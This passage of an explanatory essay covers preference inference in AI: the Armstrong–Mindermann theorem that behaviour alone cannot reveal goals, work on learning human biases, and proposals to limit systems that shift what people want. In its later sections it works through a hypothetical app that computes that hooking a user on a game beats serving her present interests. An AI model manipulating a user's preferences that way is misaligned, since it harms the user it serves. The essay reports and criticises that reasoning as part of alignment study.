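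They then asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people who were told that the walker knew the town and had been to the café before rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. In another, 71 people who were told nothing about the walker wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a false belief (perhaps she didn't know that the nearer donut shop was open) or a liking for one particular shop, and the program's top three explanations matched theirs. When 50 people saw the three trips, 54 per cent of their judgements favoured the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so they may have been evenly split.

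The experiments show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do. They can't show that either is right, since the walkers were imaginary, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work. The program also treats a walker's undiscounted utilities as her preferences. On that assumption Alice's donut is a lapse, but someone could equally argue that she undervalues donuts when they are far away, and the same doubt arose over the office workers' snacks.

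### One choice and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such doubts are unavoidable if behaviour is the only evidence. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and irrationality. The agent's behaviour, or policy π, is what it does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π.

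Suppose Joe can take fruit or cake and takes the fruit. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for fruit | Reward for cake | Why Joe takes the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | He takes fruit whatever the rewards are |

A program designed to give Joe what he wants should serve him fruit if the first explanation is true and cake if the second is. If the third is true, he has no goals, and it doesn't matter what the program serves.

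The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Joe's lunches are therefore compatible with any goal, including a passion for cake.

It would not help to watch him for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows everything Joe would do in every situation, so further observation could tell the observer nothing new. For any planner p, define its opposite −p as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. Then

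(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so an anti-rational Joe with reversed goals acts exactly like the rational Joe everywhere. Asking him doesn't help either, because answering is another action. An anti-rational Joe who hates fruit would also give the answer that serves him worst, and say that he loves it.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all of Joe's rewards doesn't change his behaviour, but it doesn't change how he ranks the options either. Two different goals sometimes lead to the same action in one setting, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a rational agent in other settings.

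A program that can't rule out any goals can do a lot of harm. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and Joe's true rewards are −1 for fruit and 1 for cake. If the program always serves fruit, he loses 2 compared with the best choice, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin to choose the food limits his expected loss to 1, whichever he likes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever a program does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

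### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest, and "Joe likes fruit" sounds simpler than "Joe hates fruit and always does what he hates". Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short piece of code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
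2. Anyone who has the policy can write three explanations with a little extra code. One is the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts of that explanation.
3. These three explanations are therefore among the shortest there are, although none of them says anything useful about what the agent wants.
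4. Any other explanation (p, R), including a sensible one, has a mirror image (−p, −R) of about the same length, since the code only has to reverse two signs.

One explanation is that Joe is perfectly rational and his reward function rewards whatever he does. On this account, he wanted to do everything he did, including dropping his tray. An economist who treated every act as a revealed preference would reach the same conclusion.

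The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Joe is a single character and all the others are enormously long, but she would have to know the sensible explanation first. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference between an explanation and its mirror image would favour the shorter one by about a thousand to one. However, that difference would depend on whether "maximum" or "minimum" is easier to write in the language, not on anything about Joe. Simplicity still can't identify the sensible explanation if we count the program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't help either, because the mirror image of a sensible explanation meets that requirement whenever the original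 does.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are much longer than the three useless ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also depend on who wrote it, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answers to Allais's gambles are rational. If the conjecture is false, favouring simpler explanations might rule out more than they think, but it would still not distinguish Joe's goals from their opposites.

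### What counts as a bias

Hume held that premises about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as an instance of this, and call the missing premises normative assumptions. Calling a choice a bias attributes it to the planner instead of the reward function, and behaviour alone doesn't determine which attribution is correct.

Some of these assumptions are hard to dispute. Nobody seriously believes that Joe always pursues what he hates, and excluding anti-rational planners rules out the mirror-image explanations. But excluding them doesn't help with Clara, who puts a higher price on a mug if she already owns it. Her higher price may be biased, or her lower one, or neither, and all three explanations predict both prices. Critics of preference purification complained that economists had no evidence for an inner rational agent, and the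 theorem implies that no record of Clara's choices, however long, could provide it.

Evidence other than behaviour might reveal an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, whom she may want to beat or to flatter by letting him win. She has strong cards, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. If she wants the money, she has looked at her cards and expects to win. If she wants Bob to win, she has judged from his manner that his hand is better. The same action fits two opposite goals, but her reasoning would distinguish them, because it uses her cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second. If Alice is human, the observer would have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, which is also a hard problem.

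In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong proposes using the models that people already have of one another. He compares three cases in which a single detail changes what someone will pay for chocolates. The prices in the table are invented, and are the same in each case to show the similarity.

| Detail that changes | Prices | Is the difference a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has just thought about a high or a low number | $10 or $6 | Almost everyone says yes |
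| The seller is polite or rude | $10 or $6 | People disagree |
| The chocolates are delicious or disgusting | $10 or $6 | Almost everyone says no |

The number case comes from real experiments. Researchers asked people for the last two digits of their social security number, then whether they would pay that amount for the chocolates, and then how much they would pay. People with higher digits named higher prices. Armstrong hasn't tested the other two cases, but he is surely right that people pay more for chocolates that taste good.

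A program given only the prices would have no basis for treating the three cases differently. People do treat them differently, and they mostly agree about the first and the last, so Armstrong suggests that programs should learn these shared judgements and use them as the missing assumptions. A program buying chocolates for someone could then disregard the digits and take the taste into account.

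The proposal works best in cases that hardly anyone found difficult to judge. Buyers who pay less to a rude seller may want to punish him or to avoid an unpleasant conversation, and a person could reasonably want either. People also disagree about Clara's mug and Allais's gambles. People who agree may also be wrong, since a whole society can share a mistaken idea of what is sensible for women or disabled people to want. And even if everyone agrees that the digits cause a bias, we still don't know whether the chocolates are worth $10 to the buyer, $6, or something in between.

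### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a program could work with. They wanted to avoid listing biases in advance, because a wrong list can be harmful. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that attributes this to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

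They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated agent that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They assumed that each agent plans in the same way on similar grids. The theorem still applies under that assumption, so they also either gave the program the agent's goals on some of the grids or had it start from the assumption that the agent was close to rational. The table shows the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over twelve kinds of agent.

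| What the program assumed or learned | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed a rational agent | 67.0% |
| Assumed random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from grids with known goals | 89.5% |
| Started near rationality, then learned planner and goals together | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and goals together from nothing | 2.6% |

The result in the last row is what we would expect from the theorem. That version learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted, but it was the best at predicting the agent's moves. On new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of a rational agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near rationality.

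Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. A neural network is an imprecise planner. When the agent was rational, the network trained on known goals recovered 86.9 per cent of the reward, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact model. But when the agent made random errors that the exact model didn't allow for, that model's score fell to 8.7 per cent.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased behaviour can reveal more about goals than rational behaviour does, if the observer knows the bias. For example, if Joe makes random errors with β = 1, he takes fruit over cake 73 per cent of the time when he likes it better by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when he likes it better by 3. A perfectly rational Joe takes the fruit every time in both cases, so his choices don't show how strongly he prefers it.

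They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in 20 small random environments. With enough data, the observer learned more from an irrational agent than from a rational one at some setting of every kind except the one modelled on loss aversion. They also simulated a driver with one of four possible goals, so an observer who learned nothing would give the true goal a probability of 25 per cent. The figures below, converted from their results, are the typical probability (a geometric average) that the observer gave to the true goal after watching.

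| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The driver who planned furthest ahead merged between two other cars whatever her goal was. The short-sighted drivers did the same unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because Chan and colleagues told the observer which bias the agent had. When the observer wrongly assumed random errors, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. It often did better when it knew the right kind of bias, even if it had the degree wrong. All of the agents were simulated, because researchers can check a program's guess about a real person's goals only if they already know those goals.

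Chatbot developers have since relied mainly on a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's answers and a program learns a reward function from their judgements. The standard version also treats people's errors as random.

### Systems that change what people want

A system that acts as well as observes may change the preferences it is trying to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertisements. If people buy a product after seeing such an advertisement, a program may conclude that they wanted it.

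They show that a program could do this even if it doubted that the new preferences were genuine. Suppose an app can serve Ana's present interests and achieve a value of 10, or get her hooked on a simple game. The game would score 60 by the preferences she would then have, but only 8 by her present ones. If the app gives a probability of just 0.1 to the hypothesis that the new preferences are the ones that count, hooking her has an expected value of

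0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2,

which is more than 10. The app profits from choosing preferences that are easy to satisfy. Their definition of overriding someone's goals, as putting her where she acts badly by those goals, has an awkward consequence, which they acknowledge. Because it has no neutral starting point, an app that merely fails to make Ana perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

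Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems which people use every day will inevitably influence what they want, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions that people expressed, although expressing an emotion is not the same as having a new preference. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time along with the rest of the world, partly because of what the system does and how it presents the options. The system should try to improve her well-being within five limits:

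- It should not increase conflict between her momentary wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- She should endorse the result by the preferences she has at the end.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The endorsement rule would be useless on its own. Elster argued that if people adapt completely to whatever they get, they will endorse any policy, so an app that hooked Ana thoroughly enough would satisfy the rule. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. It compares her expected preferences at each time t with those she would have had under some baseline. The distance between them, Δ(t), must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of the distances must not exceed a set total.

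As written, though, the first part of this limit restricts how far her preferences have moved, not how fast. If the maximum is 6, an app may shift her preferences by 5 overnight, but not by 1 a day for a week. The baseline is also a problem for people like the labourer. If it is life behind a locked gate, the limit protects the preferences the gate produced. Kanwal and Tran recognize that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where discrimination or addiction has already shaped someone's preferences. They offer a formal sketch, with no experiments, and leave others to choose the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance.

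Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. This rules out the game because Ana's present preferences count against it. But they object that under this rule the system would probably have to do nothing in most real situations, because nearly any help is worse than doing nothing by some set of preferences.

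In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem begins with representing people by their preferences at all. A ranking of career above family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A website may record a user's wish for friendship as time spent scrolling, which its owners count as daily users and its investors as revenue. Economists have tried to repair preferences by laundering them or excluding suspect choices, but Edelman and colleagues point out that each repair relies on an outside judgement, such as what counts as full information, a point close to what the theorem implies.

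Some researchers propose "thick" models of value, which record why someone cares about something and how their values support one another, and which exclude fads and addictions from the start. In a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer, such as whether it is kind or supportive, and sets aside political slogans and anything that matters only as a means.

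Thick models explicitly supply the assumptions that behaviour lacks, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a value. The father who forbade his daughter to go to university might say that he was defending a value. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also warn that people who talk to a language model may accept whatever it suggests, a risk that also applies when a language model conducts the interviews. Researchers could measure this influence by interviewing the same people twice, using programs that suggest different considerations, and comparing the answers.
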